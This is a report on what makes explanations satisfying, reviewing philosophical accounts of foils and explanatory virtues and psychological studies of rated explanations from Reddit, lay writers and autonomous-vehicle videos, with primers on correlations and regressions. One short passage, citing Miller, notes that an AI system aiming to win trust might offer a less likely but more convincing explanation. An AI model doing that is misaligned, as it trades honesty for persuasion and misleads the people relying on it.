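# What makes an explanation good: evidence from everyday answers to "why" questions, and its use in judging language models

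## What an explanation is and how its quality is judged

An explanation answers a question about why something is so. Parents, doctors and strangers on internet forums give explanations, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots, which compose text by predicting it piece by piece. Some explanations satisfy people more than others that seem equally accurate. Psychologists have tried to find out why, mostly by asking people to rate explanations. Philosophers have argued for much longer about what makes one explanation better than another.

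The explanations in this report tell a reader why something in the world happens, such as why leaves turn red in autumn or why the price of eggs went up. The writer may be an expert, an amateur or a machine. Explainable AI, a neighbouring field, deals more narrowly with how a computer system can explain a particular decision to its users. Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications for that field in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, but most of what he reviews is about people explaining things to other people, so it is useful outside the field too.

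### The explanandum and the foil

Philosophers call the fact or event to be explained the *explanandum*. If a child asks why a bouncing ball stopped, the explanandum is that the ball stopped, which the child takes for granted.

An older school of philosophy held that to explain a fact is to derive it from general laws and starting conditions. In the early 1980s, Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel independently proposed a different account, according to *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a post on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts. They held that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened *rather than* something else, and that a good answer has to address that alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the alternative, which people rarely state, the *foil*.

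Garfinkel's example is the American bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that that's where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but the reply explains why he robs banks rather than, say, corner shops. The explanandum is the same in both cases and only the foil differs, yet Sutton's answer suits the second foil and sounds like a joke with the first. (According to the fact-checking site Snopes, Sutton never said the line.) In *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation*, Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues also give a second answer attributed to Sutton, "Because I enjoyed it. I loved it," which would have told the priest something about why he chose robbery.

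Whether a true statement is a useful answer depends on the foil. Miller imagines someone asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is also a reason to do that.

The foil also narrows down which causes to cite. Every event has a vast number of causes, in principle going back to the Big Bang, and people don't want to hear all of them. Lipton's rule is to cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller also discusses the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Faulty seals seem to explain better than oxygen in the atmosphere why Challenger exploded when other shuttles did not, because oxygen is present at every launch, whereas most shuttles did not have faulty seals.

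The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber argue that some why-questions have no foil. They argue that people ask these questions out of curiosity, to learn how a fact fits into the world, and that the right answer is an unbroken chain of causes. They think contrastive questions come mostly from surprise. Many questions on explanation forums look like they come from curiosity, so it would be rash to assume that each has one definite foil.

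### Four ways to answer the same question

Even when the explanandum and foil are settled, answers can differ in kind. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) compared four kinds in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*. An everyday question that Miller uses, "Why does this pen contain ink?", illustrates the differences.

| Kind of explanation | What it offers | Why does this pen contain ink? |
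|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | How the thing comes about, through causes, parts and processes | Someone filled it with ink. |
| Functional (also called teleological) | What the thing is for | Pens are for writing, and that takes ink. |
| Formal | The category the thing belongs to | It is a pen, and pens contain ink. |
| Circular | The explanandum again, with no cause or purpose added | There is ink inside it. |

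Some questions rule out one kind of explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Ball bearings were designed to be round for a purpose, but planets aren't round for any purpose, so a functional explanation of a planet's shape would be false even if it read well.

Formal explanations, such as "it has ink because it is a pen," carry some information, though they can look as empty as circular ones. From this one, a listener learns that the ink has to do with the object's being a pen, and that other pens probably have ink too. Formal explanations work best for features that a thing has because of its kind. A queen bee has a stinger because she is a bee. Almost all domesticated queens also have a dab of paint on them, but "because she is a queen bee" is a bad explanation of the paint, which a beekeeper put there to find her more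 easily.

The kinds of explanation are not always easy to tell apart. Vasilyeva and colleagues wrote several circular explanations, including one for why a microorganism rises to the surface of the sea: "Because some things can rise to the ocean's surface." Strictly speaking, this gives a new but useless fact rather than a restatement. An answer several sentences long can also mix kinds, giving a mechanism in one sentence and a purpose in the next.

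### Explanatory virtues

A property that is supposed to make an explanation better goes by the name of an *explanatory virtue*. Four of them come up constantly.

- **Simplicity** means using no more causes or assumptions than the facts require, a principle that William of Occam and Isaac Newton both urged and that the philosopher Paul Thagard restated as making fewer special assumptions.
- **Breadth** means accounting for many facts at once, which Herbert Feigl, a philosopher of science, made part of the aim of scientific explanation.
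- **Internal coherence** is how well the parts of an explanation fit together, and Thagard built a theory of explanation around this kind of fit in 1989.
- **External coherence** is how well an explanation fits what the reader already believes, a sense of the word that goes back in psychology to Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin in 1985.

An explanation can also have an *explanatory gap*, a missing step between the stated cause and the effect. For example, "Leaves turn red because their chlorophyll breaks down" is true, but a reader who does not know that chlorophyll makes leaves green cannot tell why its breakdown would change their color.

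Simplicity is the hardest of the four to define. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, Lombrozo notes that a simple explanation might be one that involves few things, involves few *types* of thing, has a concise description, or could not have been adjusted to fit other results. These definitions can conflict, since a brief explanation may still cite five causes.

The virtues matter to philosophers partly because of *inference to the best explanation*, a form of reasoning that Gilbert Harman named in 1965. It treats the goodness of an explanation as a sign of its truth. For example, a detective reasons this way when he concludes that the butler did it because the butler's guilt would explain the evidence better than any rival hypothesis.

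### What a rating might measure

Researchers who collect ratings cannot assume that link holds. A high rating might mean that the explanation is true, that readers found it satisfying, that they felt they understood, or that they actually learned something.

*Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) begins with an example that helps distinguish these. In 2014 a group of researchers suggested that the ancient Egyptians could have moved the enormous stones of the pyramids on sleds, pouring water on the sand to reduce friction. The *truth* of this explanation depends on whether the Egyptians did so, and the evidence includes friction experiments and a tomb painting from 1880 BCE in which a figure pours water in front of a large sled. *Explanatory satisfaction* is how pleasing a reader finds the explanation. *Felt understanding* is the reader's belief that they now know how the stones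 were moved. Liquin and Lombrozo measure something close to it, perceived learning, by asking people how much an answer has taught them. *Actual learning* can be measured only by having the reader do something with the explanation, such as take a multiple-choice test on it or recall it from memory.

There is good reason to expect people's satisfaction with an explanation to differ from how much they learn from it. Liquin and Lombrozo cite earlier research in which people's judgements of how well they had understood a passage bore little or no relation to their test results, and other work in which people greatly overestimated how well they understood how things work. In their own studies, satisfaction was closely related to perceived learning but only weakly to tested learning.

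An explanation can also satisfy people without being true, and the explainer sometimes has a motive to give one like that. Miller notes that an explanation can be meant to persuade as well as to inform. He adds that an AI system meant to win a user's trust might in some cases do better with a less likely explanation that the user finds more convincing. Anyone who optimises for satisfaction alone risks unintentionally favouring such explanations.

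The wording of the question put to raters matters a lot. Vasilyeva and colleagues told participants to rate how good each explanation was, not whether it was true. Other researchers ask how satisfying an answer is, or how far the rater agrees that it is a good explanation. Scores from these questions probably overlap heavily, but none of them measures accuracy or learning.

### Invented and natural explanations

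Psychologists have usually written the explanations for their experiments themselves, keeping them to a sentence or two with one cause. Vasilyeva and colleagues invented sixteen living things and artifacts, so participants had no prior opinions about them. One was the glenta, a microorganism with light-seeking receptors that make it rise to the surface of the sea by day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Every participant read the same facts, and each explanation except the circular one used a different part of them. If people then rate one kind of explanation above another, the reason cannot be unfamiliar facts or a more trusted author. The main advantage of invented material is that the experimenter can change one thing and see how it affects the ratings.

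The drawback is that these explanations are unlike those in ordinary life. Real answers often run to paragraphs and combine several causes with examples, asides and hedges, so a preference among one-line answers about glentas might not hold for them. The usual task is artificial too. The Psychonomic Society's *It's Tricky to Build an Explanation Machine* describes the dominant method as presenting explanations A and B and asking which one people prefer. In daily life, people seldom have a set of explanations to choose from and have to come up with one themselves.

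For these reasons, some researchers turned to *natural explanations*, which people write to answer a question rather than to test a psychologist's hypothesis. The researchers take them from forums, textbooks and question-and-answer books, or ask laypeople to write them. In one project listed by the NOMIS Foundation (2023), laypeople wrote and rated thousands of answers to why-questions. Researchers can use such a collection to check whether a preference found in the laboratory also holds for real prose, and to find features that no experimenter had thought to vary.

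Collecting ratings of natural explanations is a much weaker way to learn what causes readers to prefer one, because good features tend to occur together. Someone who knows three causes of an event may also write more, and write better, and ratings alone cannot show which of these readers liked. Researchers can address this by combining observation with experiment. They can find a pattern in natural explanations, then take some of them, change only the feature in question, and have new readers rate the results.

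### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence comes as rating scales, correlations and regression coefficients.

Vasilyeva and colleagues used a scale from 1 (a very bad explanation) to 9 (a very good one), with a midpoint of 5. In their first experiment, with 412 participants, functional explanations averaged 7.15, mechanistic ones 7.07, formal ones 3.56 and circular ones 1.88. The difference between functional and mechanistic explanations is small enough to be chance, but both averaged more than five points above circular ones, which is over half the scale. An average doesn't show how much scores vary, so researchers also report the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average (1.58 points for the mechanistic explanations). Nobody knows whether the step from 2 to 3 feels as large to a rater as the step from 7 to 8, so an explanation that scores 8 can't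 be called "twice as good" as one that scores 4.

A *correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. In *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people guess the foil. They showed people short scenes, such as a woman opening a window, each with three possible alternatives. One group chose the alternative that someone asking "why?" had in mind. Another chose what could have happened instead. Across 45 alternatives, the percentages of the two groups choosing each one correlated strongly, at .82. A third group chose what they expected to happen next before learning what did, and their percentages correlated with the first group's at only .58.

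The square of a correlation, shown in tables as *R*², is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight line based on the other can account for. A correlation of .82 gives about two thirds, and Besch and Gerstenberg report .67.

A *regression coefficient* measures how much the outcome changes, on average, when the predictor goes up by one unit. For "could have happened instead" the coefficient was 0.82. If one alternative drew ten percentage points more votes than another as something that could have happened, the regression line predicts about eight points more votes for it as the foil. The 95% interval, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is, ran from 0.64 to 0.99. The correlation was also 0.82, but this is a coincidence. The two can differ because only the coefficient depends on the units and spread of the numbers. For prior expectation, the coefficient was 0.45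 and the correlation was 0.58.

Coefficients are harder to interpret when a regression has several predictors, because each describes the effect of one predictor with the others held fixed. When Besch and Gerstenberg put all their predictors into one model, the coefficient for prior expectation went from 0.45 to −0.37. Prior expectation and "could have happened instead" correlated at .86, so once the model includes one of them, the other adds little and its coefficient can easily have the wrong sign. The negative coefficient therefore doesn't show that people avoid choosing an expected event as the foil. The same problem can arise with features of real explanations, such as length and number of causes.

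Averaging ratings from fifty people smooths out individual quirks, so correlations between averages are usually larger than correlations between single ratings. A feature that predicts an explanation's average rating very well may still poorly predict what any one reader will think of it.

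## Explanations found online and rated by readers

One good source of natural explanations is "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of the discussion site Reddit where people post questions and strangers try to answer them in plain language. The psychologists Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2017) took 24 answers from the section, which then had about seven million visitors a month, and asked other people to rate them.

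The researchers picked eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations* gives two examples: why college tuition has gone up and why doctors, despite their training, sometimes catch Ebola from their patients. The researchers looked for questions that had drawn many answers and votes from users. They chose answers that named different causes or offered different evidence, and that visibly differed in complexity, generality and how much they relied on experts.

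The raters were 240 people in the United States who did small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers dropped five for answering a question despite instructions to leave it blank. Each of the remaining 235 read one answer to one question, and about ten people read each answer. They first rated their agreement that it was a good explanation on a 7-point scale, then rated it on 20 other attributes. Most attributes appeared on their own page so that people could not look back at their earlier ratings.

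Zemla and colleagues averaged the ratings for each answer and calculated how the averages correlated with one another. Three answers to the same question are not fully independent, so the researchers used partial correlations, which account for some questions attracting better answers than others.

### What went with a good rating

Fourteen of the 20 attributes predicted quality at the usual threshold, meaning that chance alone would produce a relation that strong less than 5% of the time. With 20 tests, however, one will pass on average even if nothing is related to anything. The standard remedy, a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. Six attributes still passed:

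- how well the parts of the explanation fit together (internal coherence)
- how well the writer articulated it
- whether it had gaps
- whether the reader thought it was true
- whether most people would agree with the general rule behind it
- whether there were a number of possible alternatives to it

The other eight included external coherence, complexity, generality, novelty, how much the explanation explained, and whether an expert seemed to have written it. Zemla and colleagues think the correction is probably too strict, because they planned all the tests in advance and many of the hypotheses overlap. The eight are therefore better described as less certain, rather than refuted.

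Six attributes did not predict quality even at the looser threshold. Three were about the reader or the question: how much the reader already knew about the subject, how complex an explanation they wanted, and whether they thought the explanandum needed explaining at all. The other three were about support: whether the explanation referred to an expert, whether its evidence was credible, and whether its evidence was relevant. Oddly, evidence made no detectable difference, perhaps because short forum answers don't contain enough of it to rate.

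The researchers also measured some features of the answers directly, without asking the raters. The main correlations with quality were as follows.

| Feature of the answer | Who or what supplied it | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | Raters | .82 |
| Articulation | Raters | .79 |
| Gaps | Raters | −.65 |
| Number of root causes | Researchers' diagrams | .64 |
| Number of words | Word count | .60 |
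| Complexity | Raters | .49 |
| External coherence | Raters | .47 |
| Average steps from root cause to explanandum | Researchers' diagrams | .08 |

Internal coherence accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation in quality and external coherence for a little over a fifth, based on their squared correlations. When the researchers put both into one regression, internal coherence remained a strong predictor (.73), but the coefficient for external coherence dropped to .21, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few answers.

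Zemla and colleagues suggest that people seldom think of rival explanations unprompted, so they judge the one they are given by its internal qualities. Or most people may know little about why, say, tuition has risen, and so have few beliefs for an explanation to contradict. Either way, the result is a bit worrying, because a false explanation can be internally coherent.

### Articulate answers and readability formulas

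The correlation of .79 for articulation suggests that readers may respond to an explanation's polish as well as its content. Zemla and colleagues found that answers people called articulate tended to be longer (.64), use rarer words and contain a higher proportion of nouns.

The answers that people found well written also scored higher on the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (.63), a formula that uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. They scored as harder to read on a related formula, Flesch Reading Ease.

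But of these surface features, only the number of words correlated significantly with quality. The other correlations were all below .31. The researchers call this peculiar. If grade level correlates with articulation, and articulation correlates with quality, one might expect grade level to correlate with quality too.

Not necessarily, because correlations don't pass along a chain like that. If *a* is the correlation between grade level and articulation, and *b* the correlation between articulation and quality, then the correlation between grade level and quality can lie anywhere in the range

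*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = .63 and *b* = .79, the correlation between grade level and quality could be anywhere from about .02 to .97. If grade level were related to quality only through articulation, we would expect a correlation of about .63 × .79, or .50, but the actual figure was well below that. So the long words and sentences that helped an answer sound articulate were probably not what made it seem a good explanation.

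*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. After grade-level scores were reversed so that a positive correlation meant agreement, the correlation with people's ratings of reading ease was only .16.

One of the summaries described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. People rated it fairly easy to read, averaging 4.05 out of 5, but most of the readability formulas put it at college level or higher. The writer had explained that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease, which helps readers a lot, but a formula based on syllable counts and sentence length doesn't measure that benefit.

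People seem to have a broader idea of readability. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), raters commented on explanations written by the language model GPT-4. Several mentioned simple words and short sentences, but one praised an explanation for giving enough detail to understand why copper is used in wires, which is a judgement about the explanation as much as the prose.

With only 24 answers, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed a real but modest relation between grade level and quality.

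Zemla and colleagues point out that an intelligent person might be good both at writing and at working out the causes of things. So the correlation for articulation also doesn't show that polishing the prose of a poor explanation would help it.

### Counting the causes

Answers that people rated as more complex also got higher ratings for quality (.49), though the researchers had expected the opposite, as Occam's principle would suggest. But a complex answer might cite many separate causes or go into great detail about one.

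To separate these, the four authors drew a causal diagram for each of the 24 answers. They searched the text for causal language and drew each cause or effect as a point, with an arrow from A to B wherever the answer presented A as a cause of B, even if A was not enough to bring about B by itself. They left out flowery language, remarks about the writer's credentials, and facts with no causal connection to the rest. From anecdotes, they included only the causal relations illustrated.

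They then counted the *root causes*, the points with no arrow leading into them but with a path leading to the explanandum. Suppose someone wrote that tuition went up because states cut their funding, which left colleges short of money, and because easy loans let students pay more. The diagram would have four causes, but only the funding cuts and the easy loans would be root causes. The shortage of money and students' ability to pay more wouldn't count, because the answer gives a cause for each.

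Answers with more root causes got better ratings, with a correlation of .64. Because answers with more causes may also explain more things, the researchers controlled for the number of final effects in each diagram and for readers' own ratings of how much the answer explained. The correlation was almost the same (.63). In a second experiment, they added causes to explanations, and the answers with more causes again did better.

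Detail also mattered, if word count is a fair measure of it. In a regression that included both length and root causes, each predicted quality, with coefficients of .52 and .51. Adding articulation lowered the coefficients to .26 for length and .43 for root causes, and neither remained significant. The three features overlap too much for 24 answers to show how much each contributes.

Longer explanations tend to get more approval on other sites as well. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites work by Obaidi and colleagues on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The perceived usefulness of an explanation there was associated mainly with its length, whether it included code, when it was posted and the writer's reputation. A positive or negative tone made little difference.

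The diagrams were less useful for studying gaps. Readers gave lower marks to answers that seemed to have gaps (−.65), so Zemla and colleagues expected answers with longer causal chains, which fill in more of the steps, to get higher marks. They found no such relation (.08). Perhaps what counts as a gap depends on what the reader already knows, so even a five-step explanation can leave out a link that some readers need.

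### How much weight the correlations can bear

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 24 answers. Treating the answers as independent, a rough 95% interval for the complexity correlation runs from about .1 to .75, so the true relation could be anywhere from trivial to very strong. The interval for internal coherence is about .6 to .9, so that correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

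A harder problem is that, for most of the correlations, the same readers gave both ratings. Someone who liked an answer may have rated it highly for coherence, articulation and truth without considering each separately. Everyone rated overall quality first, which made this more likely. Each answer had about ten readers, so one that happened to get several generous readers would score well on everything, which also inflates the correlations between ratings.

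The word counts and causal diagrams don't have this problem, because they did not come from the raters. The correlations of .60 and .64 are therefore arguably better evidence than the larger figures for coherence and articulation. But the four authors drew the diagrams jointly, so we can't tell how closely people working separately would have agreed.

Many of the 20 attributes also rose and fell together, and Zemla and colleagues think they probably reflect a smaller number of underlying factors. The six that passed the strict test are therefore probably not six separate ingredients of a good explanation. For example, an answer with a gap in it also has parts that don't fit together very well.

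The choice of material limits how far the results apply. The researchers picked answers that differed clearly in complexity and generality, which tends to make correlations larger than they would be in a random sample from the forum. They also left out science questions because they wanted a contrast with scientific explanation. Tuition fees plausibly have many causes, but the floating of ice may not, and the researchers didn't test whether readers would want several causes in an explanation of that kind.

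Finally, the raters had not asked the questions. On the forum, askers can say when an answer doesn't satisfy them. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) uses threads from the same part of Reddit in which the asker replies with further questions or feedback and the explainers clarify what they meant. A gap in a first answer may do no harm if the asker can point it out, but someone rating that answer in isolation can only mark it down.

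### Does it matter who is explaining?

Readers gave better ratings to answers that they thought an expert had written, even after the researchers controlled for complexity, length and the number of root causes. Mentioning an expert or claiming to be one correlated with seeming like an expert (.61), but did not significantly predict quality.

Zemla and colleagues suspected that mentioning an expert helps only because it makes the writer seem more expert. They tested this with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the relation between two things runs through a third. They describe the idea as confirmed, but the result (*p* = .06) just missed the usual threshold of .05. They also tested whether complex answers do well because they make the writer seem knowledgeable, and reported that this result (*p* = .088) was not significant. The evidence for both ideas is suggestive at best.

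They regard perceived expertise as a useful clue to an explanation's quality, but not as part of what makes it good. They argue that two identically worded explanations presumably explain equally well even if only one comes from an expert, though we may have more reason to believe the expert. They say much the same about articulation.

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn emphasizes the reader's situation more. In the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, she connects explanation with the philosophical problem of testimony, or how to decide what to believe on someone else's word. We often get explanations of things we know almost nothing about, so we have to judge both how convincing the explanation seems and how far to trust the person giving it.

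On this view, a reader who can't check a claim can reasonably consider its source. Hahn doesn't say this explicitly, but she does want theories of good explanation to include trust and persuasion, which philosophers of science have mostly left aside. Her explicit remark about what people *ought* to find convincing concerns the number of causes. She says several arguments may make a stronger case than one, and not only psychologically.

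The two positions are compatible if we keep two questions apart. An explanation's source matters a great deal to whether we should believe it, but has no bearing on how well it would account for the phenomenon if it were true. But a reader who agrees that something "is a good explanation" may be answering either question.

Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested whether reading an explanation changes people's confidence in a claim. They adapted five scenarios from Zemla and colleagues' materials, such as how the Black Death ended and how Switzerland stayed neutral in the Second World War. Some participants read only a claim, such as that the Black Death subsided mostly because of quarantines. Others also read an explanation, which in this case said that people stayed at home and kept away from the infected, and that those with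 money fled to the country. All participants then rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100%.

In the first experiment, with 130 people, the explanation raised average confidence from 59 to 70. In the second, the researchers turned the scenarios into conversations and also asked how reliable the speaker was. Explaining the claim raised the speaker's reliability rating from 45 to 58. Participants might have copied one answer into the other, so in a third experiment each person answered only one of the two questions, and both effects remained.

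The last two experiments varied who was speaking. In the Black Death scenario, the speaker was either a high school student working on a project or a senior researcher at an institute for global health. The fourth experiment, with 161 people, was too small to tell whether an explanation helps one kind of speaker more than the other, so Tešić and Hahn ran a fifth with 959. In that experiment, a novice who gave a good explanation was nearly as convincing as an expert who gave none. Explaining a claim raised confidence in it from 49 to 60 when the speaker was a novice and from 65 to 70 when the speaker was an expert.

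People's prior knowledge sometimes overrode these effects. In the third experiment, people found a speaker who made a claim about how vaccines work, if anything, slightly less reliable when he explained it. Many who saw only the claim trusted him because they recognised it, and a typical comment was "His answer is what I would have said."

These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the forum correlations, because Tešić and Hahn randomly assigned what each person saw. But they measured belief, not how good people thought the explanation was. They used only explanations that Zemla and colleagues' participants had already rated well, and they suggest that a poor one might lower confidence instead. The groups that got an explanation also read more text, and no group read extra text that explained nothing.

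Readers in the forum study had to judge a writer's expertise largely from the answer itself. If explaining something well makes a person seem more reliable, the relation between expertise and quality may arise partly because readers took a good explanation as a sign of expertise.

Evidence from mock juries supports the same conclusion. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 1,853 people read an expert witness's testimony about DNA in a murder trial. In the first study, giving the witness a doctorate instead of a bachelor's degree did not significantly change how satisfying people found the same explanation. In the second, it made a small difference, but only when the witness was a man. How satisfying people found the explanation was the only consistent predictor across all three studies of how expert the witness seemed.

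## Explanations written by laypeople in answer to why-questions

Forum answers come from people who chose to write them, presumably because they thought they had something to say. In *Explanations in the wild*, Justin Sulik, Jeroen van Paridon and Gary Lupyan (2023) instead asked laypeople to answer why-questions from several domains. They collected thousands of open-ended answers, far more than the 24 in the Reddit study, and had laypeople rate them. They wanted to know which features go with better explanations, whether people can judge their own explanations, and which mental abilities good explainers tend to have.

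### The questions

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) reprint fifty of the questions, which they used as seeds for a much larger set for testing language models. Many are questions a curious child might ask, such as "Why does thunder make a noise?", "Why do flies like poop?" and "Why are manhole covers round?" Others are about people and their customs, such as why people get divorced, why fashions change and why the number 13 is considered unlucky. Much of the list is about science, which the Reddit researchers had left out.

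Nearly all the questions are about general facts, except for two about single events, the extinctions of the dodo and the dinosaurs. Most leave the foil (the contrasting case) unstated, but a few include it. One asks why glass is transparent *since it is made from the same thing as sand*, and another asks why a shout echoes in a cave but not in a regular room. An answer to the cave question has to mention a difference between caves and rooms, whereas the writer has much more freedom in answering "Why is the sky blue?"

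At least one question, "Why are women often more emotional than men?", is based on a debatable claim. Someone who doesn't accept the claim may dislike every answer, however well written.

### Purpose or mechanism

Sulik and his colleagues found that either functional content (what something is for) or mechanistic content (how it comes about) best predicted how satisfying an explanation was. They take this to support a *pluralistic* view of explanation, on which an explanation can satisfy people in more than one way.

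*Understanding 'How'* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2021) describes two lines of research that have run in parallel for decades. One emphasises that children and adults prefer explanations that give a purpose, even when the alternative is a mechanism. The other emphasises situations in which people seek out mechanisms and think them especially valuable. The finding that functional and mechanistic content both predict satisfaction counts against the view that people care only about purposes or only about mechanisms. It also counts against the view that a good explanation is always a list of causes leading up to the event.

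On this pluralist view, two kinds of content work well in an explanation, but a circular explanation can still be worse than the rest.

One reason both kinds work may be that "why" has two meanings, as Dennett pointed out. *Implicit questions shape information preferences* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2020) also discusses this. Some of the fifty questions can be taken both ways. Flowers are colorful because their petals contain pigments, and also because bright colors attract the insects that carry their pollen. Other questions are mostly taken one way. Manhole covers are round so that they can't fall through the hole, which is a purpose. A fridge hums because its compressor vibrates, and the hum has no purpose, even though people designed the fridge.

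The pluralistic result could hold even if every question had just one kind of answer that satisfied people, such as a purpose for manhole covers and a mechanism for fridges, because both kinds of content would still predict satisfaction across the whole collection. So one can be a pluralist about explanations in general and still think that a particular question calls for a particular kind of answer. Testing whether a single question can be answered satisfactorily in several ways requires experiments in which people rate different kinds of answer to the same question.

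To study content like this, researchers have to decide which explanations contain a purpose and which a mechanism. In *Explanation and inference* (2014), for example, one person read 252 written explanations of features of living things and artifacts, without knowing which experimental condition each came from, and noted separately whether each one included a mechanism and whether it included a purpose. A second person did the same for a quarter of them and agreed every time.

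| What the explanation contained | Living things | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism only | 27% | 19% |
| Purpose only | 52% | 76% |
| Both | 21% | 5% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

Scoring the two separately matters because about a fifth of the explanations of living things contained both, and a coder limited to one label would have recorded only one of them.

### Explaining what a car did

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used a similar design for single events. They showed 54 people short animated videos of traffic from above and asked them to write about what a blue car did. In one video the car turns right at a corner where a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians.

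Each person watched seven of the 14 videos and responded to four requests about each. One was to describe what the car did. Another, meant to draw out purposes, was to explain why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal. A third, meant to draw out mechanisms, was to explain how the situation influenced the car. The last was to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. These last answers are *counterfactual*, meaning they are about what would have happened if things had been different.

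A further 382 people rated the 986 answers that were not plain descriptions, with five to seven raters per answer. They judged on 5-point scales whether each answer was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These three ratings correlated with one another at more than .8, so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score.

Asking for purposes or mechanisms produced better explanations than asking for counterfactuals, by almost the same small margin (coefficients of .09 and .10), which fits the pluralistic view. But the differences within each kind were much larger. Among the answers about the purpose of the car's action at the corner, one saying that it acted "to obey traffic laws" and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. The examples of mechanistic answers ranged from 2 to 4.78.

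Counterfactual answers may have received low marks because of how they were requested. Participants were asked only to imagine changes to the scene, but raters judged their answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones, though those experiments involved much simpler decisions, such as whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit.

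The raters also judged how far each answer dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, and this predicted quality better than anything else they rated. When predictors were removed from the statistical model one at a time, removing this rating worsened the fit most, giving 14,262 on a measure where lower is better. Removing road layout and traffic laws gave 14,139, and removing the actions of other road users gave 14,108. Both of these mechanistic features also reliably predicted quality, as did the number of causes. Longer answers got better ratings too. Explanations of tuition fees on Reddit show similar patterns.

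Purpose may matter most in explanations of what cars do. A car in traffic is going somewhere, so there is nearly always a purpose to mention, which is not true of thunder. The design may also have favored purposes a little. The writers knew where the blue car was heading and the raters did not, so an answer that mentioned the destination told raters something they could not be sure of from the video. As in the Reddit study, the same people gave both ratings, which tends to inflate the relation between them.

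The writers often mentioned purposes without being asked to. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". Of the rated answers, 73% combined at least two kinds of explanation. Half of the writers believed they were explaining a self-driving car and half just a car, but this made no detectable difference to the quality of their answers or to how much purpose raters saw in them.

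Explaining what something is for may even help people understand it better in some settings. *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context* (2024) reports that functional explanations of the technology improved people's perceived and actual understanding of it, compared with mechanistic explanations.

### Who writes satisfying explanations, and do they know it?

The laypeople in *Explanations in the wild* were better at judging how accurate their explanations were than how satisfying other people found them. This may be because the two judgements rest on different information. Someone who writes that a fridge hums because of its compressor can judge whether this is accurate from what they know about fridges. But whether the explanation satisfies a reader depends partly on whether the reader knows what a compressor is, and the writer can only guess that.

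Reading a bad explanation can make people worse at predicting how others will judge their own. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) found that people were especially poor at this when they had read explanations with jargon but didn't use the jargon in what they wrote.

A writer's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for readers' ratings, though it may be of some use in judging whether the explanation is true.

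Sulik and his colleagues also looked at which cognitive abilities are associated with writing satisfying explanations. The strongest association was with the ability to solve *insight problems*, puzzles that people tend to solve suddenly, once they see the problem differently. In a standard example, someone offers a dealer a supposedly ancient coin stamped "544 BC", and the dealer knows at once that it is a fake, because nobody in 544 BC could have known when Christ would be born.

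It isn't obvious why this ability should matter more than others. Explaining something well may also require people to notice what they have been taking for granted, such as that everyone knows what a compressor is. Insight may also help people work out answers they don't already know. The association is consistent with both possibilities, and it doesn't show that practising puzzles would improve explanations.

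### From choices to scores

Ratings on a scale are hard to compare between people, because one person's 5 may be another person's 7. An alternative is to show people two explanations and ask which is better. Kedrick, Zollman and DeDeo (2024) used this method in *Cascades, Leaps, and Strawmen* to study what happens when people read other people's explanations before writing their own.

They invented three puzzling events and ruled out the obvious explanations. In the first, a social media platform called Viewify loses half of its user engagement almost overnight, despite no major outages, design changes or recent controversies. The decline is the same across age groups, and users say in surveys that they are satisfied. In the second, a successful school reform starts to fail for some students but not others. In the third, an AI system pauses before answering a question about the nature of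 happiness.

Twenty people each wrote explanations of all three events, in at most 100 words. The researchers then recruited 103 others to read pairs of explanations and choose the more satisfying one. The 20 explanations of each event form 190 possible pairs, and readers made 561 comparisons per event, or about three per pair.

To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used a *logit model*. In its usual form, such a model gives each explanation a score *s* and assumes that the chance of a reader choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

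P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Put another way, the difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that readers choose A.

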